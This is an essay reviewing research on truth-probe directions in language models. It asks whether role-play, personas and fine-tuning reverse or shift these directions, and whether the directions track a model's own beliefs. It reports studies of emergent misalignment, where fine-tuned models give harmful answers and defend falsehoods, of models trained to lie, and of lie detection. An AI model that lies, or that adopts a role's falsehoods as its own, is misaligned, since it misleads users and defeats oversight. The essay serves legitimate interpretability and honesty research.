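If a conversation changed what Gemma had learned about a topic, the change should last for a while. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by replaying a debate in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin began to swing back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

They also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic, and the model's scripted reply criticises its earlier claims. Adding this exchange moved the margin on chakra questions substantially back towards the facts, but not above zero. The margin on general questions unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues take these quick changes as a sign that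 the scores depend on the role the model is playing, not on a lasting change in its knowledge.

Stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. In these prompts, the user asks for science fiction and the model's turn contains the story. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed more after a story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious, but still far less than after the conversation on the same subject. The researchers suggest that models adapt less when the pretence is explicit.

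Timing could also explain the difference. The questions came after the story had ended, so even a direction that tracks what is true within the story would favour the factual answer. In the conversations, the role-play was still going on. The stories therefore don't show how the probe would score claims made inside the fiction.

All these results could mean that the repaired direction tracks what the current speaker believes. On opposite day, the speaker gives wrong answers but knows the right ones, so the training examples don't separate the speaker's beliefs from world truth. The chakras conversation does separate them, because a mystic is wrong about chakras but still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum. That would explain why general facts held. The two sides of a debate hold opposite views, which would explain the swings, and a science-fiction writer doesn't believe the story.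 This reading goes a little further than Lampinen and colleagues claim.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the direction still partly tracks the answer the model is more likely to give. Gemma's answers reversed along with the scores, so the two explanations make the same predictions here. Testing a role whose private beliefs differ from its public statements, such as a sceptic pretending to be a healer, would distinguish them.

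We also don't know whether the reversed scores affect Gemma's answers, because the researchers measured the scores after the answer was already in the text. They also pushed activations at the token before the answer, along a different direction fitted to predict "Yes". On the chakra questions, the push made "Yes" more likely with no conversation and less likely after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, its effect stayed much the same. An intervention that works as intended in a short prompt can therefore do the opposite later in a conversation.

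### Historical figures and what they believed

To test whether a model adopts a character's beliefs, researchers need to know what the character believes. Sturgeon and colleagues note that this is unclear for a villain such as Voldemort. They chose historical figures because records show roughly what these people believed, and because the models have learned the modern facts that contradict those beliefs. Their 15 personas are ten real people, including Charles Darwin, Ada Lovelace and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer.

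For each persona, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. The four main kinds combine truth today with what the persona would have said. These are examples for Darwin in 1882:

| | Darwin would endorse it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: light travels through a luminiferous aether | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

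The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both are false and cover matching topics, so a difference between them should reflect the persona rather than modern truth.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B these personas in four ways. The first was a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. The second was a prompt containing up to 32 questions with first-person answers about the character's life, which hinted at the character's identity without naming them. In the third, persona fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on 300 answers written in character and kept the persona prompt in place during testing.

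In Open Character Training, researchers write a short constitution that describes a character's voice and worldview, and one model answers questions by following it. They train a second model to prefer these answers to its own, then train it again on descriptions of itself written in character.

For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. These models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Afterwards, 6 per cent of the Llama model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

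Llama mostly adopted the personas. When asked who it was, it answered in character every time with the system prompt and 98.4 per cent of the time after persona fine-tuning. With 32 biographical answers, it did so only half the time, and much more often for famous figures than for obscure ones.

### Calibrated lifts and protection gaps

Sturgeon and colleagues trained logistic probes on plain true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. They placed each test statement in the user's turn and scored the activation at the statement's final token, after the persona was set but before the model replied.

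They report the results in two different units. A calibrated score z rescales the probe's raw score s so that the average false statement in the calibration set scores 0 and the average true one scores 1:

z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F),

where m_F and m_T are those two averages. The lift is the change in z that a method causes. For models whose weights had changed, they retrained the probe and recalculated the averages.

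Persona fine-tuning raised the scores of falsehoods believed in the persona's era by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. In Llama, these falsehoods ended up at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for era-true statements. Subtracting that increase puts them at about 0.38 before fine-tuning, already well above the average false statement. Obsolete theories tend to sound plausible, which may account for some of that score.

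Emergent misalignment lifted falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen. Character training fell in between, at 0.124 and 0.089. These last two figures are not quite comparable with the others, because the paper elsewhere reports the same numbers as the lift of era-believed statements minus that of era-false ones. At layer 56 of Llama, this difference was 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning.

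The protection gap is also a difference between the two kinds of falsehood:

Δ_EB − Δ_EF,

where Δ_EB and Δ_EF are the changes in the average scores of era-believed and era-false statements. But here the scores are in raw probe units. At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for 32 biographical answers. A gap of 0.93 does not mean that era-believed falsehoods moved most of the way from false to true, and it can't be compared with a lift of 0.05.

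The raw changes at layer 30 show how a gap can arise without any falsehood gaining ground:

| Change in average raw score (Llama, layer 30) | System prompt | 32 biographical answers | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| Protection gap | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.60 |

Every kind of statement scored lower under a persona, but era-believed falsehoods fell least, so they gained on other falsehoods and also on truths.

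That gain on truths affects the comparison with Lampinen and colleagues, whose margin is how far truths score above falsehoods. Without a persona, Sturgeon and colleagues report average scores of 0.41 for era-true statements and −1.10 for era-believed ones, so truths lead by 1.51. They don't say which layer these scores come from. If it was layer 30, the lead shrank to 0.81 with the system prompt, 0.58 after persona fine-tuning and 0.17 after 32 biographical answers. On this rough estimate, truths still scored higher on average, but by much less. Layer 30 is also one of the layers where this probe fell to chance on chat messages.

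Truths that a persona would reject are a stricter test because the role and the facts disagree. Prompts and persona fine-tuning didn't lower the scores of these truths significantly more than those of era-true statements. In Llama, character training lowered them by 0.146 more on the calibrated scale, and the trained models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. So prompts and persona fine-tuning spared the era's falsehoods without penalising truths not yet accepted, while character training did both.

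In Llama, controls suggest that part of the protection gap has little to do with the particular character. The character's own biography produced a gap of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for 32 answers taken at random from the other personas' biographies and 0.33 for neutral facts in the same format. In Qwen, only the character's own biography produced a positive gap.

Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether the truth probe was just detecting what the persona would say. They trained a separate probe to tell era-believed from era-false statements. It was 95.2 per cent accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. This is weak evidence that the two probes detect different things, because it rests on a plain cosine between logistic probes. For character training, they also removed the separate probe's direction from the activations, which reduced the calibrated difference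 to 61 per cent of its original size in Llama and 78 per cent in Qwen.

### Whether the model defends the claim

The researchers also tested whether a model stands by a false claim. They put the claim into the model's reply and had the user respond, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the next reply defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it. These are the results for Llama:

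| Training | Calibrated shift towards true | False claims defended | Answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 (relative to era-false) | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The persona rows cover false beliefs from the persona's era. The last row covers false statements in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to ordinary facts, but the shift shown is for the two categories on historical atrocities.

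After persona fine-tuning, the model often backed down while staying in character. Sturgeon and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which the model playing Darwin asserts that the aether carries light, then concedes under challenge that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. A modest naturalist might well have said this in 1882, so the retreat alone doesn't show that the model treats the claim as false. But the same models defended 64.9 per cent of era-true claims against the same challenge, so modesty can't explain why they defended so few era-believed ones. They defended only 0.5 per cent of era-false claims.

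The probe's scores were modestly correlated with this behaviour (0.21 on average within each persona). Among era-believed statements, the defence rate rose from about 7 per cent for those one standard deviation below the average score to 27 per cent for those one above. Some of the correlation could come from plausibility, since a plausible claim is easier to defend and may also score higher. The correlation was still 0.15 when the researchers used the change in each statement's score instead of the score itself.

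The results for emergent misalignment are harder to interpret. The misaligned models defended false claims in every category, including ordinary facts, where the probe's scores barely moved. Across the 13 categories, how often a model defended its claims was not reliably related to how far the scores had risen. The models therefore seem to have a partly general tendency to defend their claims, although the Llama model defended 56 per cent of these falsehoods and only 35 per cent of true statements. The categories where scores rose most also mix facts with values. One of the false statements calls Stalin a great leader who saved the Soviet Union, and the probe might score it higher in a model trained to give harmful advice because the model's evaluation of Stalin has changed.

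Emergent misalignment had a larger effect than training on a historical persona, and the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues trained an Ada Lovelace persona on as many examples as the misaligned model, about 7,000, with the same settings. In Llama, the falsehoods believed in Lovelace's era rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the atrocity statements in the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3.3 per cent of its false claims, and the misaligned model defended 45.8 per cent.

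### Two cosines for persona fine-tuning

Training can also rotate the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model and compared its direction with the original probe's. For persona fine-tuning in Llama, they report a cosine similarity of about 0.97 in one place and 0.82 in another.

The two figures come from different measurements. The 0.97 is for layer 30 and covers 30 personas, including fictional and present-day ones. The 0.82 is for layer 56 and covers the 15 historical personas. When Sturgeon and colleagues contrast stable persona probes with the rotation under emergent misalignment, they set 0.97 beside 0.58, but the 0.58 also comes from layer 56. The figures for that layer make a fairer comparison:

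| Training (Llama, layer 56) | Cosine with the original direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.82 | 35° |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.58 | 55° |
| Character training | 0.40 | 66° |

Persona fine-tuning still rotated the truth direction least, but the direction was stable only at layer 30. Character training rotated it more than emergent misalignment did. The size of the rotation is therefore a poor predictor of how far falsehoods moved towards true.

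A rotation can also make a lift depend on which probe measures it. For emergent misalignment, the lift on historical denial was 0.48 with the original probe and calibration and 0.29 with the retrained probe, so retraining the probe can't have produced the lift. For character training, the original probe gave a difference of only about 0.04 between the two kinds of falsehood, but the difference was 0.39 when the averages were recalculated on the trained model and the direction was kept the same. This suggests that character training brought true and false statements much closer together along the old direction, so that the same distance between two statements gives a larger difference in score on the new scale.

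### What could reconcile the two studies

The studies conflict partly because they compared different things. Lampinen and colleagues compared true answers with false ones and found a reversal. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly compared two kinds of falsehood and found that a role favours the kind it endorses. Both changes are towards the role's beliefs, but they differ in size, which several differences in design could explain.

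The persona experiments of von Klinski and colleagues fall between the two studies and test some of these differences. They gave models one-sentence system prompts for 15 characters, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician. Each model wrote its own answers to questions the character would get wrong. The researchers then placed two answers after the same persona prompt: the false one the model had given in character and the true one it had given as an ordinary assistant.

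| | Conversations on consciousness and chakras | Historical figures | Flat-earthers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | A dialogue | A description, biographical answers or training | A one-sentence description |
| Text that the probe scores | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | A statement in the user's turn | A one-sentence answer in the model's turn |
| Text that trained the probe | Chat questions, plain and reversed | Plain statements | Chat statements and forced wrong answers |
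| Models | Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B |
| Score of the role's false beliefs | Above the truth | Slightly closer to true | Below the truth |

The statements about aether came from the user, which matters if the direction tracks what the current speaker holds true. The role-played Darwin believes in the aether, but the user talking to him might not. Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing the statements in the model's own turn made no significant difference, but the appendix they cite gives no figures for that comparison.

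von Klinski and colleagues do give figures. With both answers in the model's turn, their probe ranked the true answer above the character's false one with an AUROC of 0.976 in Llama. Putting a claim in the model's own mouth is therefore not enough to cause a reversal. One reservation is that the two answers differ in voice as well as truth. The assistant's reply on the Moon landing cites evidence and expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist's begins with "It's obvious that". A probe could gain something from the difference in style, which a bare "Yes" or "No" doesn't offer. Nobody has scored both kinds of answer under the same role.

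Probes performed much better on these answers when they were trained on chat-formatted text. A probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on plain statements, much like the one used for the historical figures, had an AUROC of only 0.607. Training on the same facts in chat format, and taking the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, raised it to 0.885. A probe trained on plain text might therefore miss part of a role's effect. Sturgeon and colleagues reduced this risk by using layer 56, where their probe transferred well to chat format, whereas the 0.607 came from layer 18. Format could still have made their measurements less precise, but neither probe reversed.

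**Model.** The conversation study and the flat-earther study both tested Gemma 3 27B. Across all three models, the probe trained on forced wrong answers never fell below 0.900 on the persona answers, so Gemma's truth direction doesn't reverse every time it plays a role. Size doesn't explain the difference either. Larger Gemma models changed more over a conversation, so we would expect the 70-billion-parameter Llama to change more, not less. But no one has replayed the chakras conversation on Llama.

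Two of the characters, an astrologer and a life coach who teaches that thoughts shape reality, have an outlook similar to the model's in the chakras conversation. Truth still ranked higher than falsehood on average across the 15 characters. None of the questions concerned the model's own nature, so the consciousness results have no counterpart here.

Whether the truth direction reverses could depend more on how well the model knows the answers than on the topic. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that a model answered wrongly as an ordinary assistant, while Gemma began with only 77.8 per cent of the chakra questions right. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that persuasive prompts reversed a probe on plausible falsehoods but generally not on blatant ones. If weak knowledge makes a reversal easier, the direction may have held for general facts in the conversations because Gemma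 knew them almost perfectly, rather than because they were off topic. A conversation in which the model gradually comes to deny something it knows well, such as the shape of the Earth, would test this.

The script of the chakras conversation has the model repeatedly assert the claims that the questions are about, whereas a description of Darwin contains no such assertions. The 32 biographical answers are also dialogue, but they cover the character's life, so the model had not endorsed any of the theories before the researchers tested it on them. Their challenge test does begin with the model asserting a false belief, but they recorded only its reply, not its activations.

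Repeated assertion by the model itself is therefore the most promising remaining explanation, but no study has isolated it. It would fit the debate, where the scores changed with the side the model was arguing, and the stories, where the model's turn contained strange events but no claim that they were real. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and answers and leave longer conversations to future work, although they note that models tend to drift into such personas in longer conversations without being told to.

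## Which direction tracks the model's own assessment

Some probes still ranked true answers above false ones on opposite day, in the ally and rival game, and under a flat-earther's persona. All of them were trained on data that included prompts where the true answer differs from the prescribed one. These probes may track the model's own assessment, which the model should keep relying on under any framing. But tracking any of several other properties would produce many of the same scores.

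### Four readings of a direction that holds

A direction could track what most texts accept, which matches the model's own assessment on well-known facts. It could track whether a statement fits the facts set up in the prompt. Or it could track the answer the model is about to give.

That answer can be present long before the model writes it. Goodfire's *reasoning theater* describes probes that predict a model's final choice on MMLU exam questions while it is still reasoning. Attention probes averaged 87.98 per cent accuracy over the whole course of the reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens, the kind used to find truth directions, reached at most 31.85 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

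The table shows whether the statement that is true of the actual world or the one that is false should score higher on each reading. In the role column, the false statement is one that the role endorses. The bottom row gives the results so far.

| What the direction tracks | Negated sentence | After a false premise | Inside a story | Told to reverse answers | In a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
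| The model's own assessment | true | true | true | true | true |
| What most texts accept | true | true | true | true | true |
| Coherence with the context | no prediction | false | false | true | false |
| The answer about to be given | true | false, if the model accepts the premise | false | false | false |
| Results so far | true, in later layers | in between, and false after some persuasive prompts | none | false for probes trained on ordinary prompts, true for probes also trained on reversed ones | false after role-played conversations, true after one-sentence personas |

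These results come from different probes in different models, and it appears that no one has tested a single probe in all five settings. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained comes closest to isolating the top two rows. It ranked true answers higher when the prompt rewarded false ones, which is evidence against it tracking the answer the model is about to give. It also ranked true answers higher when a persona believed the false ones, which is also evidence against it tracking coherence with the context.

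The top two rows contain the same prediction in every column, so none of these framings can separate the model's own assessment from what most texts accept. A better test would use popular misconceptions about questions the model answers correctly when asked plainly. The direction tracks common opinion if it scores the misconception above the correction, and something closer to the model's own view if it scores the correction higher, although careful texts about a misconception usually state the correction too.

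Number comparisons count against the simplest version of the common-opinion reading. Few texts discuss whether fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven, yet the general truth direction in LLaMA3-8B separated true comparisons from false ones almost perfectly. The model must have computed those answers from more general knowledge.

### Four criteria for a belief

Another approach is to list what beliefs do and check whether a candidate direction does the same things. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes this method and notes that a different list would pick out a different mental state, such as a desire. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for belief, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They leave open whether any model has a representation that meets these criteria,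 and think it would be much less helpful to speak of a model's beliefs if none does.

Accuracy means the representation is mostly right about questions on which the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text could be reasonable and wrong. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform well. But researchers can only measure accuracy on settled questions, so they can't use a claim such as "humans have free will". On settled questions, true statements also tend to be "true and believed by most Westerners", so accuracy can't separate the top two rows of the table either.

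Coherence covers logical consistency, agreement between paraphrases, and the ability to handle combinations of sentences. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score. Researchers can test coherence without knowing whether the statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other.

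But Herrmann and Levinstein note that many things other than belief are coherent, including truth at some other possible world. A consistent novel describes such worlds, so a direction that tracks truth in the story could pass a coherence test as easily as one that tracks the model's own assessment.

Uniformity means that one method of decoding works across subjects. If a model stores truth along a single dimension but reverses the direction for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as a different method of decoding. They don't discuss framings, but the same standard would apply to a direction that reverses on opposite day. The information is still there, but an observer has to know about the reversal to read it correctly.

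They concede that a good theory of where to look could restore uniformity. Such a theory is feasible for negation, since an observer can see the word "not" and adjust for it. It is much harder for lies, because an observer would need to know whether the model was lying before deciding which way to read the probe.

Use means that the model's output depends on the representation in the way it would depend on a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone going out in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start recommending the newspaper.

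Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deceptive model also does better with true beliefs, though it uses them to mislead. If an intervention makes such a model represent a true statement as false, the model should assert that statement in order to mislead, and so tell the truth by accident. Jayabahu's interventions on models that lie to rivals came close to testing this, and in the reward-trained Gemma model they almost never produced a truthful answer.

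The four criteria apply at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some beliefs may also need to survive new information within a conversation, but leave the question open. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in models by the formal standard it applied, and proposes measuring belief stability by degree. By a graded standard, a direction that held for general science but reversed on chakras would be partially stable.

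Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria in their ACL paper, *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They rate accuracy as strong in large models and coherence as moderate. For use, they found that steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. For uniformity, they found that training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects.

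The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can hold attitudes such as belief under some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism. Functionalism defines a mental state by the part it plays in a system, and the minimal version requires relatively little.

This is evidence that some directions behave like beliefs under the stated criteria. But a direction that followed common opinion could meet all four, because uniformity concerns subject matter and coherence concerns relations between sentences. None of the criteria requires a direction to stay fixed when the model plays a role. The evidence for use also depends on which behaviour changed, because a direction that controls whether the model says "yes" would change behaviour too.

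### Decoding and use

A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Tiwari and colleagues found a small overlap between decodable and influential features, which suggests that later layers might not use the information or might read it along another direction. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

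Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for truth directions by their effects instead of by how well they sort statements. They used five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and asked for "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then adjusted a vector v by gradient descent until it did three things:

- adding v to the activations of a false statement made the model answer "Yes";
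- removing v from the activations of a true statement made it answer "No";
- removing v barely changed the model's replies to everyday instructions.

Yu and colleagues ablated (removed) v using the same subtraction as Ying and colleagues. They did this at every layer and token, so the model could not represent that direction.

They also looked for sets of up to five such vectors at right angles to one another. The weighted sums of the vectors in a set, with no negative weights, form a cone, and they tested 64 random directions from each cone. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers that the intervention made wrong.

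| Model | One direction | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

A single direction was enough to switch nearly every answer in all five models, and it worked best about 60 to 75 per cent of the way through the layers. In the three larger models, most directions in a five-dimensional cone were also enough. Yu and colleagues conclude that a single truth direction captures only part of how these models handle simple facts.

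The models clearly depend on whatever these vectors disturb, but that need not be truth. The search could just as well have found a vector that meant "answer yes", since adding it to a false statement would produce "Yes" and removing it from a true one would produce "No". The everyday instructions don't rule out such a vector, because few of them call for a yes-or-no reply. When Yu and colleagues let the models answer freely, some replied "Sí" or "Nein", so the vectors aren't specific to the English words "Yes" and "No". They could still represent agreement in general.

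Removing a single direction switched nearly every answer, which also fits this explanation. If the model stored truth separately along five directions, it should still be able to use the other four. The switch therefore suggests that the removals disrupted a later step that produces "Yes". Asking the model to answer "No" to true statements would help to decide between the explanations, because removing a truth direction should then push the answers towards "Yes", while removing an agreement direction should leave them at "No".

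The comparison with ordinary truth directions is weaker than it appears. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector in each set had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and the later vectors had cosines of around 10⁻⁹. Yu and colleagues take the near-zero cosines as a sign that the later vectors encode additional structure. But two unrelated vectors in that model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. Values millions of times smaller are unlikely unless the search kept the later vectors at right angles to the difference of means.

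A more convincing test of whether a model uses the direction would measure something other than its verdict on the statement. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes* (2025) measures whether a model retracts an answer it has just given. Steering the model towards treating its answer as correct suppressed retractions. Steering it the other way strongly promoted them, and also tended to make the model generate further information for checking the answer, such as a person's birthplace. Someone who doubted an answer might do the same, so the direction has some of the effects of a belief.

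However, this direction didn't always match the facts. The models represented answers they stood by as correct and answers they retracted as incorrect, even when the reverse was true. Jayabahu found a similar pattern in the instructed Gemma model, where the direction that had true and false the wrong way round influenced answers more. The most accurate direction may therefore not be the one that most influences answers, and a search for the model's own assessment needs a direction that is both accurate and influential.

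### Probes that found a character's opinion

One way to avoid choosing labels is to search for knowledge by its structure, as contrast-consistent search (CCS) does with pairs of opposite statements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this structure is not specific to knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, with the value 1 or 0. Take the probe that outputs h for the answer "yes" and 1 − h for the answer "no". Its CCS loss is

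(1 − h − (1 − h))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

which is the lowest possible value. A probe can therefore satisfy CCS perfectly while detecting whether the question mentions a banana.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried almost exactly that. They gave DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B film reviews labelled positive or negative and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other methods that need no labels fell to chance accuracy in identifying whether a review was positive. Many of the CCS runs instead identified the added word perfectly.

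In a more realistic version, the prompt includes the opinion of a character called Alice, who is again randomly assigned to think the review is positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's actual sentiment. When plotted, the activations formed two main groups, one for each opinion, with smaller groups inside them for positive and negative reviews. So the model still represented the sentiment, but less prominently than Alice's opinion.

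The prompt also describes Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, and ends with the words "I think it is". A model that predicts text well should predict a next word that matches Alice's view. So the probes may have detected the answer the model was about to give, which here was the same as Alice's opinion.

In a third experiment, the prompt replaced the explicit statement with a description of Alice's general attitude, which affected only how she would classify texts about companies. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, learned her opinion. On other topics, the probes worked fairly well. This resembles the role-played conversations, in which the scores reversed on the topic of the role but held for general facts.

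These experiments used older models and mostly concerned the sentiment or topic of a text, but the problem they revealed is still unsolved. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more sophisticated methods will also have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates, because any consistent character's opinions have the structure these methods look for. Schouten and colleagues left specific people out of their data to reduce this risk, but acknowledge that they can't separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

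Labels alone don't show which direction tracks the model's own assessment, because on ordinary prompts they also match the opinions of the assistant the model plays. To separate the model's assessment from the assistant's opinions, the training data would have to include speakers who are sincerely wrong as well as speakers who lie.

### Why a truth direction would depend on context

The account that Ravfogel and colleagues give of why truth directions emerge implies that they should respond to the surrounding text. In the paper's toy setting, each training example contains two facts, such as France and its capital followed by Churchill and his nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first and use the result to predict the second. When there are many possible answers, knowing whether the example is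 truthful saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second fact. This is a full bit if half of the examples are truthful, but only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. That small gain may explain why the models took much longer to develop a truth direction than to memorise the facts.

The toy model checks a fact by subtraction. When it reads "France" and "Rome", its activation contains the answer it has stored for France minus the answer it has just read:

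β₁u(stored) − β₂u(read),

where each u is a vector of length 1 that stands for one answer, and vectors for different answers are at right angles. If the two answers differ, the squared length of this expression is β₁² + β₂². If they are the same, it is only (β₁ − β₂)², so a true statement leaves a shorter activation. The model then rescales the activation to a fixed length, which magnifies everything else in it and makes the next prediction more confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that true and false examples can't be separated by a straight boundary at this point without the rescaling, but can be with it.

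In the toy setting, "truth" is the answer that occurs most often with a subject in training. The model has learned nothing else, so the direction there can only follow what most texts accept. On this account, a false sentence in the prompt should also affect how the model treats the next one. Ravfogel and colleagues report that false text at the start of a prompt influences the later predictions of full-sized models.

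The toy model predicts that confidence will weaken after a falsehood, but not reverse. After a false first fact, the correct answer to the second question ties with another answer, because a random falsehood gives no clue about which falsehood comes next. This could help explain the smaller gaps between true and false after denied premises, but not a full reversal on opposite day.

The reasoning is different for yes-or-no questions, which the paper doesn't consider. If an unreliable speaker always gives the opposite answer, that answer is as predictable as the truth. A model can then reduce its errors by predicting the false answer, but it still has to represent the true one to work out its opposite. The same training pressure would favour separate directions for the facts and the expected answer, which is roughly what Jayabahu found in the middle and late layers of models trained to lie.

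The toy results are also compatible with truth directions that don't depend on text mixing true and false examples. A linear separation appeared even when Ravfogel and colleagues trained the simplest version of the model on true examples alone. But when the model could also learn which tokens to attend to, it stopped using the earlier fact and could no longer handle false examples.

### Whether any role is the model's own

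All of this assumes that a model has its own assessment, separate from the roles it plays. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan disputes this. In his view, a chat system plays characters, including the helpful assistant, and none of them expresses the model's own beliefs, so no frame would reveal what the model really believes.

His best-known illustration is a guessing game in which a person asks a chat system to think of an object and then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the system names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the system may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never chosen one and was only playing the part of someone who had. The debate that Lampinen and colleagues replayed supports the same view, since the truth scores changed with the side the model was arguing.

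This argument also casts doubt on whether any prompt is free of framing. A bare sentence about Paris suggests a reference work or a quiz, and a question suggests a knowledgeable assistant. If so, a probe trained on plain statements measures what the implied writer would accept as true, and calling this the model's own assessment treats one role as special without a reason.

One reply is that facts about the world don't behave like the object in the game, because a capable model will place Paris in France however often someone regenerates the answer. A model may also rely on a fact while playing a role that denies it, as Gemma did when it gave wrong answers on opposite day. On the opposing view, these stable facts are the model's own because they explain what it does across very different roles.

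Herrmann and Levinstein defend the possibility of such beliefs against a related argument from Shanahan, who holds that a bare language model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences. They reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because that helped them reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. In their earlier paper, they call the existence of such beliefs largely an empirical matter.

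A defender of the role-play view can accept that the facts are stable and still deny that they are beliefs. Two actors playing opposing characters might consult the same encyclopedia without the encyclopedia or the theatre believing what is in it. They would say that believing something means treating it as settled when deciding what to do, so information isn't a belief just because every role can draw on it. The chakras conversation partly supports this objection, because the scores there followed the role rather than the facts Gemma had given without it.

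Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, describe a mechanism that would suit the role-play view. Their prompts state that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and models correctly report both her belief and the cup's real colour. Steele and colleagues found that the two colours share a subspace of the activations, and that a separate mechanism selects which one to report. In three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they used questions about belief to identify the part of the activation that carries the colour. Swapping in that part moved answers about reality 87 to 95 per cent of the way.

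If models treat truth as they treat the colour of the cup, no direction would represent the model's own view. The same direction would hold whichever verdict the current frame calls for, and reversals would come from a change in which verdict is selected. But the prompt supplied both colours, so "reality" here means the facts of a short story, not what the model learned in training. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* also reports that changing the separate representations of different agents' beliefs altered how well models reasoned about other minds.

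Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) treats beliefs as internal representations that arise in response to a given input. By that definition, a model can believe different things under different prompts, and none of those beliefs has to be its real view. The definition used here is stricter because it requires the model to keep relying on the assessment when a framing favors the opposite judgment.

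That requirement matters for lie detection. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They warn that a role-play prompt may lead a model to sincerely believe the falsehood, in which case it isn't lying and a detector would be correct not to flag it. Checking what the model believes requires another form of lie detection, so the check is partly circular.

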